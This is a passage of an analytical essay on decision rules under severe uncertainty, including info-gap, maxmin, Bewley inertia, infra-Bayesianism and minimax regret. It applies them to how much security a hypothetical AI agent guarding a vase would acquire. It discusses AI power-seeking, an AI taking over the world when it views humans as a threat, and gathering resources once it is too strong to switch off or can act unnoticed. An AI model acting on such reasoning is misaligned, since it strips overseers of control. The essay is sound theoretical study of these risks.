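| Loss the government will tolerate | Precision forces | Traditional forces | Total budget | Robustness (α̂) | Loss if the estimates are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (expected utility) | 4.27% | 2.11% | 6.38% | 0 | 0% |
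| 5% | 5.15% | 4.02% | 9.17% | 0.144 | 0.33% |
| 10% | 5.97% | 6.22% | 12.19% | 0.302 | 1.26% |
| 15% | 6.78% | 8.74% | 15.52% | 0.475 | 2.77% |
| 20% | 7.61% | 11.56% | 19.17% | 0.667 | 4.88% |
| 25% | 8.46% | 14.68% | 23.14% | 0.882 | 7.57% |
| 30% | 9.31% | 18.06% | 27.37% | 1.148 | 10.82% |
| 35% | 10.17% | 21.11% | 31.28% | 1.493 | 14.11% |

A government that tolerates a 5% loss spends 9.17% of its resources, nearly 50% more than the expected-utility maximiser. Its loss stays within 5% as long as its estimates are off by no more than 14.4%, for example if the chance of attack is 46% rather than the estimated 40%. If its estimates are right, it gives up only a third of one per cent of consumption. The government at the bottom of the table spends almost five times as much as the expected-utility maximiser and gives up 14% of consumption if its estimates are right.

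Ben-Gad and colleagues call the larger budgets "hardly surprising", since the government is insuring itself against estimates that are too optimistic. They find the mix of forces more interesting. About three quarters of the extra money between the top and bottom rows goes to traditional forces, because the worst models put more weight on the most damaging attacks and traditional forces do the most to prevent those.

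This explanation is correct but incomplete, because a second set of their results suggests that much of the change comes from having a bigger budget. These results give the best split for a government that has to spend exactly 20% of its resources. If it trusts its estimates, it gives 54% of that budget to traditional forces, compared with 33% in the expected-utility row of the table. If it wants as much robustness as possible, it gives them 61%. So a wish for robustness changes the size of the budget a lot, but changes the mix only slightly once the size is fixed.

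### What the budget depends on

Ben-Gad and colleagues argue that a government can't simply plan for the worst possible attack, because there is "no known worst case". The government doesn't know how wrong its estimates are, and α has no upper limit, so any set of models can be enlarged to include something worse. They therefore ask how much error a budget can withstand, rather than picking a set of models in advance.

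In their own example, though, the models do approach a limit. The chance of attack can't exceed 100%, and losses can't exceed total destruction. As α grows, the worst case approaches an attack that is certain to happen and destroys everything. A government that planned for that would find all budgets equally useless. The info-gap government avoids this problem because it stops considering larger errors once its result falls to the minimum.

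The budget therefore depends heavily on the chosen minimum. Raising the tolerated loss from 5% to 35% more than triples the budget, and info-gap theory doesn't determine which value in that range the government should choose. Ben-Gad and colleagues acknowledge that it can choose any value "from cautious to cavalier". A company's minimum may come from the need to break even, and a government's may come from its legal obligations. It's harder to see where an AI agent would get a minimum for its vase, unless its developers gave it one.

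The numbers also depend on formulas for the chance of attack and the damage, which Ben-Gad and colleagues chose for illustration and did not fit to data on wars. The direction of the result is more believable than the amounts, but it follows from the assumption that both kinds of forces make attacks rarer and, in general, milder. If spending did nothing against the worst attacks, a government that feared them would have no reason to spend more.

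They offer two historical cases, neither of which tests the model. From 1930 to 1935, France spent between 0.5 and 1 per cent of its output each year on the Maginot line, a chain of forts meant to stop a German invasion with few French casualties. In 1940 nearly all the forts worked as designed, but the German army went round them through the Ardennes. In Iraq in 2003, an American battalion near Baghdad had intelligence about one approaching brigade but met three. The information network that planners hoped would replace heavy armour had failed, and the battalion was saved by its heavy armour.

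Both stories show that a defence can do very well under the expected conditions and collapse under others, but not that anyone could have told beforehand which defences would collapse. Ben-Gad and colleagues group the Maginot line with satellites and precision weapons because it promised few casualties and failed badly. But it was a fixed line of concrete manned by a large conscript army. France rejected the alternative of a smaller, professional, mobile force, which sounds much more like the modern precision forces that Ben-Gad and colleagues consider fragile. An agent preparing for future AI systems would have to know which of its own defences were fragile before it met a rival that could get round them.

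A country also differs from the vase agent because its losses can be partial. It can lose 10% or 60% of its output, so it makes sense to spend money on keeping losses moderate. An agent guarding a museum of a thousand vases might do the same, favouring reliable defences that saved most of the collection. But a single vase is either intact or not, so an agent guarding one can only change its chance of losing it.

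Unlisted rivals cause a deeper problem, because both this version of info-gap and Hansen and Sargent's rule can make an agent more afraid only of rivals it has thought of. In this version of info-gap, every admitted model rescales the best estimate. If the government gave some level of damage zero probability, that probability stays at zero however large α becomes. Hansen and Sargent's opponent faces the same restriction, because it too can only multiply the original probabilities.

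### Whether info-gap is maxmin under another name

Ben-Haim has presented info-gap as radically different from earlier theories. Sniedovich argues that it is an ordinary case of maxmin, and his proof turns the search for robustness into a game:

1. The agent picks an act and claims a margin of error, α.
2. An opponent picks the worst model within that margin.
3. The agent scores α if the act still meets its minimum, and zero otherwise.

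An agent that maximises its worst possible score in this game will always choose the act with the greatest info-gap robustness.

Ben-Haim (2010) replies that the two rules can still lead to different choices, which the vase example can illustrate. Suppose a wall gives the vase a 99% chance of survival if the agent's best estimate is right, and that chance falls by ten percentage points for every unit of error. With a hidden vault, the chance starts at 93% and falls by five points per unit. The agent thinks the error could be as large as two units, and it wants at least a 90% chance of survival. At two units, the wall gives 79% and the vault 83%, so a maxmin agent picks the vault. An info-gap agent picks the wall because it keeps the chance at 90% or better up to 0.9 units of error, while the vault does so only up to 0.6.

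Ben-Haim accepts that an observer could always describe this choice as maxmin by supposing that the agent expected a smaller error. For example, a maxmin agent that assumed an error of at most 0.9 units would also pick the wall. But he argues that the agent itself isn't free to adjust its beliefs until the result looks acceptable.

Sniedovich and Ben-Haim are both right about this. Sniedovich's opponent attacks the agent's margin of error, while the maxmin agent in Ben-Haim's comparison worries about the result itself, so it is no surprise that the choices differ. But the example complicates the case for more security, because the info-gap agent chooses the defence that does worse against the strongest threat it believes possible. It does so because it has given up on meeting its minimum against that threat.

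Sniedovich's other criticism matters more for unknown rivals. He proves that once the range of possibilities extends slightly past the point where an act fails, widening the range further doesn't change the act's robustness. Suppose the agent's best guess is a rival of strength 100, and the agent's wall holds up to 150. The wall's robustness is the same whether rivals could reach 200 or two billion. Sniedovich therefore considers info-gap a local analysis around a guess that, by assumption, nobody should trust. *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* likewise equates info-gap robustness with the radius of stability, an established measure of how far a system can move from a chosen point before it stops meeting its requirements.

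He uses a choice between two investments to show how much the guess matters. The investor wants a return of at least 10. If the best guesses at the investments' values are 16 and 14, the info-gap choice is to put 60% of the money in the first. If the best guess is 20 for both, the choice is an even split, and the robustness score almost doubles. An investor under severe uncertainty has no good reason to start from one set of guesses rather than the other.

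According to Ben-Haim, the analysis isn't local because the sets of models keep expanding, usually without limit. The sets do expand, but that doesn't answer the proof, because robustness depends only on where an act first fails. He agrees that changing the best guess will usually change the decision, but argues that the agent isn't trusting the guess, since it is asking how wrong the guess can be. Yet an agent that replaced its probabilities with info-gap robustness because any single number seemed arbitrary would still be basing its defences on a single number, its best guess.

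Ben-Haim's proxy theorems are a better defence of info-gap. Under particular conditions, any change that makes an act more robust also makes it more likely to succeed, even though the agent doesn't know how likely that is. For example, a thicker wall against one rival of unknown strength is both more robust and more likely to hold. But a vase agent with no other use for its resources already makes success as likely as possible by maximising expected utility. Where the theorems apply to such an agent, they justify info-gap by showing that it leads to the same defences as expected utility, so info-gap adds nothing to the agent's demand.

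### Robust plans and control over resources

Philosophers have also used the idea of robustness to predict what AI systems would do. In *Robustness and Resource Control*, Levinstein and Rushing (2023) distinguish several meanings of the claim that an AI would seek power. One is control over resources that matter to humanity, such as money, energy and other people's decisions. Another is "goal robust power", the ability to achieve a fixed goal even when circumstances change. In their example, two people are taking a bus to the airport. If it breaks down, the one with money for a taxi can still catch the plane.

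They expect an advanced AI with goals to want this kind of robustness, for much the same reason that a chess player tries to control the centre of the board before knowing how the game will go. This supports part of the case for more security, because an agent that can't foresee what its rivals will do has good reason to prefer plans that survive surprises. The taxi fare shows how spare resources can help.

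But Levinstein and Rushing argue that which plans are robust depends on the AI's goal and on what else it can do, so they don't conclude that it would gather as many resources as it could. Their example is an AI that wants to calculate the digits of π. Turning everything into computers might be the fastest way, but it could leave the AI vulnerable to other superintelligences or to cosmic accidents. The AI might instead spread hardy microbes that calculate π through the galaxy, or look after an economy that keeps producing better chips. Levinstein and Rushing remain agnostic about whether AI systems would seek control over resources, and put the chance that an advanced AI would seek power in a way that threatens humanity's existence at about 25%.

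For the vase, the most robust plan might then be a fortress, or a hiding place that no rival had any reason to search. Fixing the goal removes some of the uncertainty that makes Levinstein and Rushing agnostic, but it doesn't settle which plan is better. They also don't compare decision rules. An expected-utility maximiser would want money for the taxi too if it thought the bus might break down.

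Levinstein and Rushing do describe circumstances in which taking over the world could plausibly be among an AI's best options. One is that the AI sees humans, or another AI that humans might build, as a genuine threat to its survival. The vase agent is in roughly that position, since it could no longer protect the vase if a rival removed the agent. They say such an AI could turn to more aggressive measures, but they don't estimate how many resources it would want.

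## The case that planning for the worst demands less security

In the vase examples so far, fear of being wrong made the agent want more protection, except when the opponent in Hansen and Sargent's rule could change the agent's estimate with almost no penalty. Each unit of protection then improved the worst case by less than the agent gave up for it, and the same can be true for a maxmin agent. An agent that plans for the worst might also want less protection because it sticks to what it is already doing, because gathering resources is itself dangerous, or because it wants only a guaranteed minimum.

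### Defences that make no difference

Suppose the vase agent can't rule out two rivals. One has a 50% chance of destroying the vase, and each unit of protection halves that chance. The other gets through any defence the agent can afford. With survival worth 1,000 units, a maxmin agent gives a purchase of x units the value

V(x) = 1,000 × min p(x) − x

where min p(x) is the vase's chance of survival against the worse of the two. Against the second rival that chance is zero whatever the agent buys, so V(x) = −x and the agent buys nothing. An expected-utility maximiser that thought there was a 10% chance of facing the unstoppable rival, and a 90% chance of facing the other, would buy eight units. It would treat the unstoppable rival as bad luck and prepare for the one it could stop.

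This argument from futility holds even if defeat isn't certain. If a rival succeeds 99% of the time however thick the walls are, thicker walls still don't improve the worst case. But the argument holds only if defence is almost completely useless. If ten units gave the vase even a 2% chance against the second rival, they would be worth 20 units to the maxmin agent, so it would buy them. The argument also assumes that the agent has no other way to improve its prospects, such as making sure that nobody builds that rival.

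If resources have no other use, the futility of gathering them doesn't give the agent a reason to stop. V(x) is then zero for every x, so hoarding and doing nothing tie, and the agent's choice depends on how it breaks ties. If it broke them by looking at its second-worst case, it would keep gathering resources to protect the vase from the rival it could stop.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised pessimistic learning agent that can instead defer to a mentor. The agent ranks models of the world by how probable they seem, keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches a chosen level, such as 95%, and applies the maxmin rule to those. When its worst-case value is zero, it lets the mentor choose its next action. The mentor can be a human or a policy that the designers already know to be safe. A vase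 agent built this way would respond to a hopeless threat by doing whatever its mentor chose, which may or may not be to build a fortress.

### Keeping to the plan

The economist Truman Bewley proposed a rule that makes an agent reluctant to change anything. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, a paper he first circulated in 1986, describes an agent that prefers act a to act b only if a is better under every model in its admitted set M:

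Σ P(s) × U(a, s) > Σ P(s) × U(b, s) for every P in M

This leaves many pairs of acts unranked, so Bewley adds the rule of Knightian inertia, under which the agent keeps the status quo unless it prefers an alternative.

Suppose the vase agent considers two models possible. Without protection, the chance of loss is 1% under one and 50% under the other. Each unit of protection again halves the risk and uses up one unit of value. The table shows the agent's average gain or loss from two possible changes.

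| Change | If the threat is 1% | If the threat is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| From three units of protection to four | −0.4 | +30 |
| From eight units of protection to seven | +1 | −1 |

An agent with three units doesn't buy a fourth, even though it would be worth about 31 times its cost if the larger threat were real. An expected-utility maximiser who gave the two models equal weight would continue to seven units, and a maxmin agent would continue to eight. Bewley draws the same contrast for ordinary insurance. He expects people who follow maxmin to be "very apt to buy insurance", while inertia might explain why markets for many kinds of insurance don't exist.

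The second row shows how the result reverses. An agent that already has eight units doesn't give one up, because that would be a mistake if the threat were 50%. The status quo in Bewley's rule is whatever the agent planned to do, so an agent that plans to gather resources carries on until stopping is better under every model. In this example, an agent with 20 units would cut back, but not below six. An agent with nothing would buy at least three, and could go straight to any number up to eight. Because agents stick with what they were already doing, within a range, one that was already gathering resources may keep far more than one that wasn't.

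A softer version of inertia has the same property. In *Online Discrete Optimization in Social Networks in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty*, Raginsky and Nedić (2013) model an agent that is penalised for departing from its default mix of actions. The penalty is relative entropy, which Hansen and Sargent also use to penalise their imagined opponent. Suppose an AI agent gathers resources 10% of the time by default, and gathering is attractive enough to multiply the odds by 2.7. It then gathers 23% of the time. If its default is 90%, and gathering is unattractive enough to divide the odds by 2.7, it still gathers 77% of the time.

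Bewley acknowledges that inertia "is not a consequence of rationality". In his strictest version, it applies only to options that the agent had given zero probability of appearing. An agent that foresees an option can plan for it, and sometimes must. Bewley's example is someone who will earn either 3 or 5 in the future and thinks the chance of earning 3 is between 1/6 and 1/3. If they ignore a small chance of being offered insurance, they can reasonably borrow 2 now, and will then have no reason to buy insurance if the offer comes. But borrowing slightly more and planning to buy a little insurance is better at every probability in that range. Similarly, an AI agent that already worries about future rivals can foresee opportunities to protect itself, so strict inertia may not stop it from taking them.

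Bewley's looser version is for agents that can't plan for everything, and it suits an agent that can't list its rivals. He doubts that powerful computers would solve the problem, because "the limiting factor is imagination, not computational capacity". Inertia also keeps an agent that can't rank all its options from trading in circles, since the agent accepts an unexpected offer only if the swap is better under every model it considers possible.

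But inertia won't stop an agent whose resources have no other use. Bewley assumes that an agent prefers any act that does better in some circumstances and worse in none. Such an agent would therefore take every free unit of resources that helped against at least one possible rival, even if it didn't help against the strongest. The agent would have a reason to refuse only if gathering resources could do harm.

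### When gathering is dangerous

Gathering could often do harm, because humans or other AI systems might retaliate. If the agent can't put a probability on their reaction, it has two worst cases to consider.

Suppose resources are useful only for protecting the vase, and the agent considers two models possible. In the first, a rival has a 50% chance of destroying the vase, and each unit of resources the agent gathers halves that chance. In the second, there is no such rival, but each unit gathered adds a 5% chance that somebody destroys the vase in response.

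| Units gathered | Chance of loss to a rival (first model) | Chance of loss through provocation (second model) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 1 | 25% | 5% | 25% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 10% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 15% | 15% |
| 4 | 3.1% | 20% | 20% |

A maxmin agent stops at two units, although it would never stop under the first model alone. An expected-utility maximiser would gather six units if it gave the second model a 10% probability, but none if it gave that model a 90% probability. So pessimism about provocation caps the maxmin agent's demand, but doesn't always make it smaller than the expected-utility maximiser's.

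Economists have had a similar argument about monetary policy. Some early applications of robust control recommended that central banks react more strongly to bad news when they were uncertain. Barlevy (2009), in *Policymaking under uncertainty*, argues that this came from the particular situations those economists studied. He starts from a 1967 model by William Brainard, in which a central bank tries to cancel a disturbance x by changing an interest rate. If a change of one unit has an average effect of k, with variance σ², the best response is

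r = x / (k + σ²/k)

When k and σ² are both 1, the bank cancels only half the disturbance, because a stronger response would make the outcome more volatile. Uncertainty about other shocks doesn't affect the response, since the bank can't change those shocks.

Brainard's bank knows the relevant probabilities, but Barlevy finds that robust control also leads to a weaker response in a variant of this model. In other settings, both approaches lead to a stronger one. By analogy, an AI agent that doesn't know how others will react to its acquisitions has a reason to hold back, whichever rule it follows. The comparison is loose because the vase agent can't mend the vase, whereas a central bank can correct an overreaction later.

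Cohen and Hutter prove more generally that designers can make an agent so pessimistic that it will almost certainly never cause a given kind of event for the first time, even if the designers don't know how to define that event. If no AI system had ever seized a power station, their agent would probably not be the first, unless its mentor had it do so. The proof assumes that one of the agent's models is exactly right, and the agent would need far more computing power than any real system has. The result also doesn't rule out acquisitions with a precedent, such as buying land, so how much the agent gathers depends on what is normal, as with inertia.

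Fear of provoking others also restrains an agent only while someone can punish it. Once the agent is too strong to switch off, or can gather resources unnoticed, the danger in the second model shrinks and the agent goes back to worrying about its rival.

### A guaranteed minimum

The economist Herbert Simon called settling for a good enough option "satisficing". A robust satisficer wants an option that is good enough under every model it considers possible. Suppose the vase agent wants at least a 99% chance of survival. The largest threat it considers possible is a 50% chance of loss, and each unit of protection halves that chance. Six units reduce the worst-case chance of loss to about 0.8%, which meets the agent's goal.

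A maxmin agent would buy eight units if they cost something and would never stop buying if they were free. The satisficer needs only six in either case. A guaranteed minimum therefore gives the agent a stopping point even when gathering more is free and safe, whereas futility and inertia do not.

The amount of security the agent needs depends on how its minimum chance of survival is set. A 95% chance would require four units, and a 99.9% chance would require nine, one more than the maxmin agent buys. No amount would make survival certain. If the agent allowed for the possibility of a rival it could never stop, it couldn't guarantee any minimum above zero.

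An agent that needs no more resources may still take them. A satisficer finds eight units and eight million equally acceptable once its guarantee holds, so a habit or a minor second goal could make it keep gathering. An info-gap agent has a direct reason to keep gathering, because it also wants a wide margin of error. Seven units keep the chance of loss below 1% even if an attack on the undefended vase would be certain to succeed, but this assumes that each unit halves the risk, which the agent may doubt. However many units it has, one more would let the guarantee hold even if each unit protected slightly less, so it might never stop if resources were free.

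### Pessimism with a prior

The futility argument gives the same treatment to every rival the agent can't rule out. Infra-Bayesianism, which adamShimi credits on the AI Alignment Forum to Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, combines worst-case reasoning with ordinary probabilities. It is meant to let an agent learn about a world that none of its hypotheses describes exactly. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Kosoy explained that an agent's hypotheses have to be simpler than the agent, so none of them can fully describe it. They also couldn't fully describe a rival more complex than the agent. Cohen and Hutter avoid this problem by assuming that the agent's models include the true one.

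An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of models. One hypothesis might fix the rate of burglaries, for example, while leaving the behaviour of a future AI system completely open. The agent gives each set Mᵢ an ordinary probability ζᵢ, finds the worst case within each set, and averages the results:

V(a) = Σ ζᵢ × [ min over P in Mᵢ of Σ P(s) × U(a, s) ]

The discussion of *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* illustrates this with a gambler and a meteor. The gambler assigns 95% probability to the game working normally and 5% to a hypothesis under which anything could happen, including a fatal meteor strike. In the worst case under the second hypothesis, the gambler dies whatever they do. That hypothesis therefore adds the same amount to the value of every action and doesn't affect which one is best.

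This undermines the futility argument. Suppose the vase agent puts its stoppable and unstoppable rivals in separate hypotheses, with probabilities of 90% and 10%. It then buys eight units, as the expected-utility maximiser did. If it puts both rivals in a single set, it buys none, so whether it gives up depends on how it groups the rivals. With separate hypotheses, the unstoppable rival still affects the decision because protection uses resources whichever rival exists, but the agent gives up only if the probability of the unstoppable rival is above 99.6%.

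One participant in the discussion objects that a meteor doesn't make all actions equal, since tearful goodbyes would still be worth something. A maxmin agent might therefore spend much of its time on them. But this happens only if the agent has no probability estimate for the meteor. If it thinks the meteor is unlikely, it makes only preparations that sacrifice little in a normal world, such as calling its parents. An AI agent with several goals might behave similarly. A maxmin agent facing a rival it couldn't stop would turn to whatever the rival couldn't spoil, while an infra-Bayesian agent would do so only if that sacrificed little or the rival were likely.

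Another worry is that an agent with very broad Knightian uncertainty might always choose the null action, leaving everything as it is, because for almost any action it can imagine a model under which that action is a disaster. This extreme restraint requires the null action to look safer than the others. For the vase agent, though, doing nothing also has a terrible worst case. Very broad uncertainty would therefore give it no reason to prefer inaction, because its options would look equally hopeless, as in the futility argument.

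Supporters of infra-Bayesianism reply that an infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst only about what it can't learn. Some of its hypotheses exclude most disasters, and it gives those hypotheses more weight as their predictions succeed. After watching a thousand harmless deliveries, the agent would stop treating every delivery as a possible attack.

This reply is persuasive for events that happen often, but weaker for traps, which are actions with irrevocable consequences. According to *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, neither classical nor infra-Bayesian learning theory has a good account of what an agent should do when there might be traps, and the real world is full of them, "most notably death". For the vase agent, leaving the vase undefended against a strong enough rival would be a trap. The agent can learn how good its locks are from failed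 burglaries, but once a rival gets past all its defenses, it would be too late to use what it learned.

### Giving up and having enough

A maxmin agent that can't stop its worst rival and a satisficer with six units might look the same to an observer, because neither is gathering resources. But the satisficer has stopped because its demand for security is met, while the maxmin agent has given up on protecting the vase, which is no safer as a result.

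The difference would appear if somebody invented a shield that gave the vase a 50% chance against even the strongest rival. The maxmin agent, which had spent nothing before, would spend up to 500 units on it. The satisficer would spend nothing, because its guarantee already held against every rival it considered. The inertia agent that stopped at three units would spend little more than one unit on the shield, the most that any further protection could be worth to it if the threat were really 1%.

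Evidence could have the same effect as an invention. If the maxmin agent found a reason to rule out its unstoppable rival, its demand would jump from zero to eight units. If survival were worth a million units, and protection followed the slower pattern from the earlier examples, demand would jump to 706 units. A satisfied agent could start gathering again, but only if it came to think a stronger rival was possible or to doubt its own defences. Developers who had watched an AI system leave resources alone for years would therefore need to know why before giving it access to a better defence.

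## How strong a rival the agent refuses to rule out

An agent that plans for the worst case has to decide which rivals to consider. The same defense might work well against a weak rival, less well against a stronger one, and hardly at all against a far stronger one. The agent's demand would then depend on the strongest rival it considered, and considering a stronger one could raise or lower that demand.

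### Defence as a contest

In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock proposed a formula for contests in which every side spends resources and only one wins. It works like a raffle, in which each side's chance of winning is its share of the tickets. In *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, Hirshleifer (1989) points out that battles, elections, strikes and lawsuits are contests of this general kind. Applying the formula to an AI agent guarding a vase is an analogy, and the numbers below are invented.

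Let the vase's survival be worth 1. The agent buys x units of defence at a cost of c each, and faces a rival whose strength, r, is measured in the same units. The vase survives with probability x/(x + r), so the agent wants to maximise

x/(x + r) − cx

One more unit raises the chance of survival by about r/(x + r)². The agent keeps buying until that equals c, which gives

x = √(r/c) − r

If r is at least 1/c, the agent buys nothing, because even the first unit isn't worth its cost. The table shows the results when c is 0.01.

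| Rival's strength | Best defence | Chance the vase survives | Value after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 90% | 0.81 |
| 4 | 16 | 80% | 0.64 |
| 25 | 25 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 64 | 16 | 20% | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Demand rises with the rival's strength until that strength reaches 1/(4c), which is 25 here, and then falls. Kelsey and Melkonyan (2018) explain in *Contests with Ambiguity* that a stronger opponent makes a contestant's next unit of effort more useful when the contestant is ahead, so it raises its effort, but less useful when it is behind, so it reduces its effort.

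### The same rivals under five rules

Suppose the agent can't tell whether it will face a weak rival of strength 1 or a strong one of strength 64. An expected-utility maximiser that thinks the two equally likely buys about 10 units. A maxmin agent, which judges each purchase by its worst case, plans for the strong rival and buys 16. But if the strong rival has strength 100, the expected-utility maximiser buys about 8.3 units and the maxmin agent buys none.

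Two other rules treat the worst case less severely. The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested in 1951 that people might weigh the worst case against the best one:

H(a) = α × (worst-case value of a) + (1 − α) × (best-case value of a)

Here α measures pessimism, and setting it to 1 gives maxmin.

Minimax regret compares each act with what would have been best in hindsight. The regret of act a in state s is

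R(a, s) = [highest U(b, s) of any available act b] − U(a, s)

The agent finds the largest regret each act could bring, then picks the act for which this figure is smallest.

The next table compares five rules as the strong rival's strength varies. The weak rival's strength is always 1. For the entropy-penalised rule, the best estimate is even odds between the two rivals, θ is 0.25, and the imagined opponent can change only those odds.

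| Rule | Strong rival 64, c = 0.01 | Strong rival 81, c = 0.01 | Strong rival 100, c = 0.01 | Strong rival 100, c = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, even odds | 10 | 9 | 8.3 | 612 |
| Hurwicz, α = 0.9 | 13.7 | 9 | 6.1 | 849 |
| Entropy-penalised | 14.8 | 9 | 4.8 | 692 |
| Minimax regret | 11 | 9 | 7.1 | 481 |
| Maxmin | 16 | 9 | 0 | 900 |

When the strong rival has strength 81, all five rules give the same answer, because nine units are the best defence against either rival. Every form of caution in the table adds protection if the strong rival is slightly weaker than that and reduces it if the rival is slightly stronger.

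There is a simple test for which way pessimism pushes. Another unit of defence does more good against the strong rival than against the weak one if

x > √(weak rival's strength × strong rival's strength)

For rivals of 1 and 64, the right-hand side is 8. The expected-utility maximiser has 10 units, so it wants more when it gives the strong rival more weight. For rivals of 1 and 100, the right-hand side is 10 and the expected-utility maximiser has only 8.3, so it wants less when it gives the strong rival more weight. Kelsey and Melkonyan derive the same condition for two evenly matched contestants who choose their own effort. They also find that pessimism always lowers effort if contestants believe their opponents' effort could be high enough.

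With only two possible rivals, the Hurwicz rule gives the same result as expected utility with α as the probability of the strong rival. Even an agent with α at 0.99 would buy 2.9 units if the possible rivals had strengths of 1 and 100. The two rules can give different results when there are more than two possible rivals. If the agent also considers a possible rival of strength 25 and thinks all three are equally likely, it would buy about 13 units under expected utility. A Hurwicz agent with α at 0.5 would still buy 8.3, because the new rival is neither the best case nor the worst.

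A maxmin agent would also buy something if it accepted that the chance of facing the rival of strength 100 was at most, say, 90%. It would then plan for exactly 90% and buy 6.1 units. It buys nothing only because it refuses to rule out a 100% chance of facing that rival. This is a much more extreme belief than thinking such a rival possible, though the two are easy to confuse.

*Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen, 2024) proposes a rule under which an agent prefers one act to another only if both its best case and its worst case are better. Against rivals of 1 and 100, buying five units instead of none improves the best case from 0 to 0.78 but lowers the worst case from 0 to about −0.002, so an agent following this rule would have no preference between them. Bardier and colleagues show that one natural way of completing such a ranking produces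 a weighted mix of best and worst cases, much like Hurwicz's.

### Why an agent that minimises regret keeps trying

Against the rival of strength 100, the agent's best choice is to buy nothing, which has a value of 0. Buying seven units would give the vase about a 6.5% chance of survival at a cost of 0.07, so the regret would be only about 0.005. Against the weak rival, the best choice is worth 0.81, so buying nothing would leave a regret of 0.81. The minimax-regret choice is therefore to buy about seven units, which leaves a regret of roughly 0.005 against either rival.

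The maxmin agent bases its choice entirely on the hopeless case, where that choice hardly matters. Regret is large only where the choice matters, so minimax regret still recommends about nine units even if the agent considers every strength from 1 upwards possible. At worst the agent wastes 0.09 on them, while buying fewer would risk a larger regret against a rival of moderate strength.

This makes minimax regret attractive for security problems, and *An Ambiguity Aversion Framework of Security Games Under Ambiguities* (Ma, Luo and Liu, 2013) uses it to allocate limited security resources. It can also lead an agent to split its resources between defences. Suppose a museum's guardian can protect each of a thousand vases with either a wall or a hiding place. Walls would save between 20% and 90% of the vases they protect, and hiding places between 30% and 60%. A maxmin guardian hides them all,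 because hiding has the better worst case. A formula in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) implies that a guardian minimising its maximum regret would put 600 behind walls and hide 400. At worst, it would save 240 fewer vases than if it had used the better method for all of them. An agent with a single vase can hedge like this only by choosing its defence at random.

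The rule of minimising the largest regret has two serious drawbacks for anyone trying to predict an agent. First, it may not give a single answer. In *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023) study a policy maker whose data can't fully reveal whether a new policy works. When the remaining uncertainty is large enough, they find that infinitely many decision rules minimise the largest regret. All of these decision rules sometimes choose at random, and they can lead to quite different policies from the same data.

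Another drawback is that the agent's choice can depend on options it rejects. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) reports that this problem is very widespread with minimax regret. Suppose someone offers the vase agent a free decoy to use instead of defences. The decoy would fool the rival of strength 100 three times in ten, but it would never fool the weak rival. The agent turns it down because it would regret having only a decoy against the weak rival. But the best possible result against the strong rival is now 0.3 instead of 0, so every purchase of defences carries a regret of about 0.3 against that rival. The agent can no longer reduce its largest regret by much, so it buys 1.1 units of defences instead of 7.1. An expected-utility maximiser would ignore the decoy and still buy 8.3 units.

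*Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) concludes that this dependence on the full set of options isn't a sound reason to dismiss minimax regret. That may be right for a person choosing a decision rule, but someone forecasting an AI agent's demand would need to know every option the agent had considered, including ones it never showed any sign of taking.

### Cheap resources and unlimited rivals

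When resources become a hundred times cheaper (the last column of the earlier table), the maxmin agent goes from buying nothing to buying 900 units, while the expected-utility maximiser goes from 8.3 to 612. Fighting the rival of strength 100 was hopeless at the old price, but at the new one the agent would fight any rival weaker than 10,000. Against the strong rival, the vase has a 90% chance with the maxmin agent's 900 units and an 86% chance with the expected-utility maximiser's 612.

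If resources are free and the strongest possible rival has any finite strength, both agents take everything they can get, as in the earlier examples. If there is no limit to how strong the rival could be, the maxmin agent buys nothing at any positive cost, because whatever it buys, some rival in its admitted set would reduce the vase's chance almost to zero.

These extremes matter because an advanced AI system might well have very cheap resources and fear very strong rivals. Its choice under maxmin would then depend on which is more extreme. If the strongest rival had strength one million and each unit cost a millionth of the vase's value, the maxmin agent would buy nothing. If each unit cost a quarter of that, it would buy a million units. A developer who knew only that resources were cheap and that the agent feared strong rivals couldn't tell these cases apart.

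An agent that maximizes expected utility gives up only if the average of 1/r, weighted by the probability it assigns to each strength r, is no more than c. If it thinks there is an even chance of facing a rival of strength 1, it will keep buying at any cost below half the vase's value, however strong the other possible rivals are. Its probabilities can still be wrong, but a small chance of an extremely strong rival can't by itself make it abandon the vase.

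### What could limit the rivals

A maxmin agent has to limit how strong a rival it considers, or it will never defend anything when defence requires a sacrifice. The laws of physics provide one limit, but it is too loose to help much. For example, a rival confined to the solar system could not use more energy than is available there, but the Sun's output is roughly twenty trillion times humanity's present energy use. If a rival's strength grew in proportion to its energy use, and humanity's present use counted as one unit, a maxmin agent that admitted a rival using all the sunlight would defend the vase only if each unit of defence required sacrificing less than about a twenty-trillionth of the vase's value.

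Computing power gives a tighter limit over short periods, because a rival that appears next year has to run on chips that already exist or that factories can make by then. But better software could get more out of the same chips, so the limit applies to the rival's hardware and not to its strength. Kelsey and Melkonyan note that a contestant's effort may have an upper limit because its money is limited or because its opponents believe it won't go higher. Budgets raise the same difficulty as chips, since a company's accounts might show how much it could spend on a rival but not how capable the resulting system would be.

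The limit also depends on how far ahead the agent plans, because a longer horizon leaves more time for someone to build a strong rival. Suppose the strongest rival anyone could build has strength 1 today and doubles in strength every year, and the agent must choose a defence now. With c at 0.01, a maxmin agent buys 24 units if the defence must last four years, 16 if it must last six, and none if it must last seven. To buy any defence, an agent with a thousand-year goal would need some reason to think that the doubling will stop or that its own resources will become cheaper just as quickly.

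An agent could combine several such limits. Manski describes how econometricians do this when data and credible assumptions leave a range of possible answers, which they call partial identification. Suppose one doctor's records imply that a treatment's survival rate is between 40% and 70%, another's that it is between 20% and 60%, and a third's that it is between 50% and 100%. If all three doctors' patients respond alike, the true rate must lie between 50% and 60%, where the three ranges overlap. The 40% to 70% range adds nothing to this result, even though it is the narrowest of the three.

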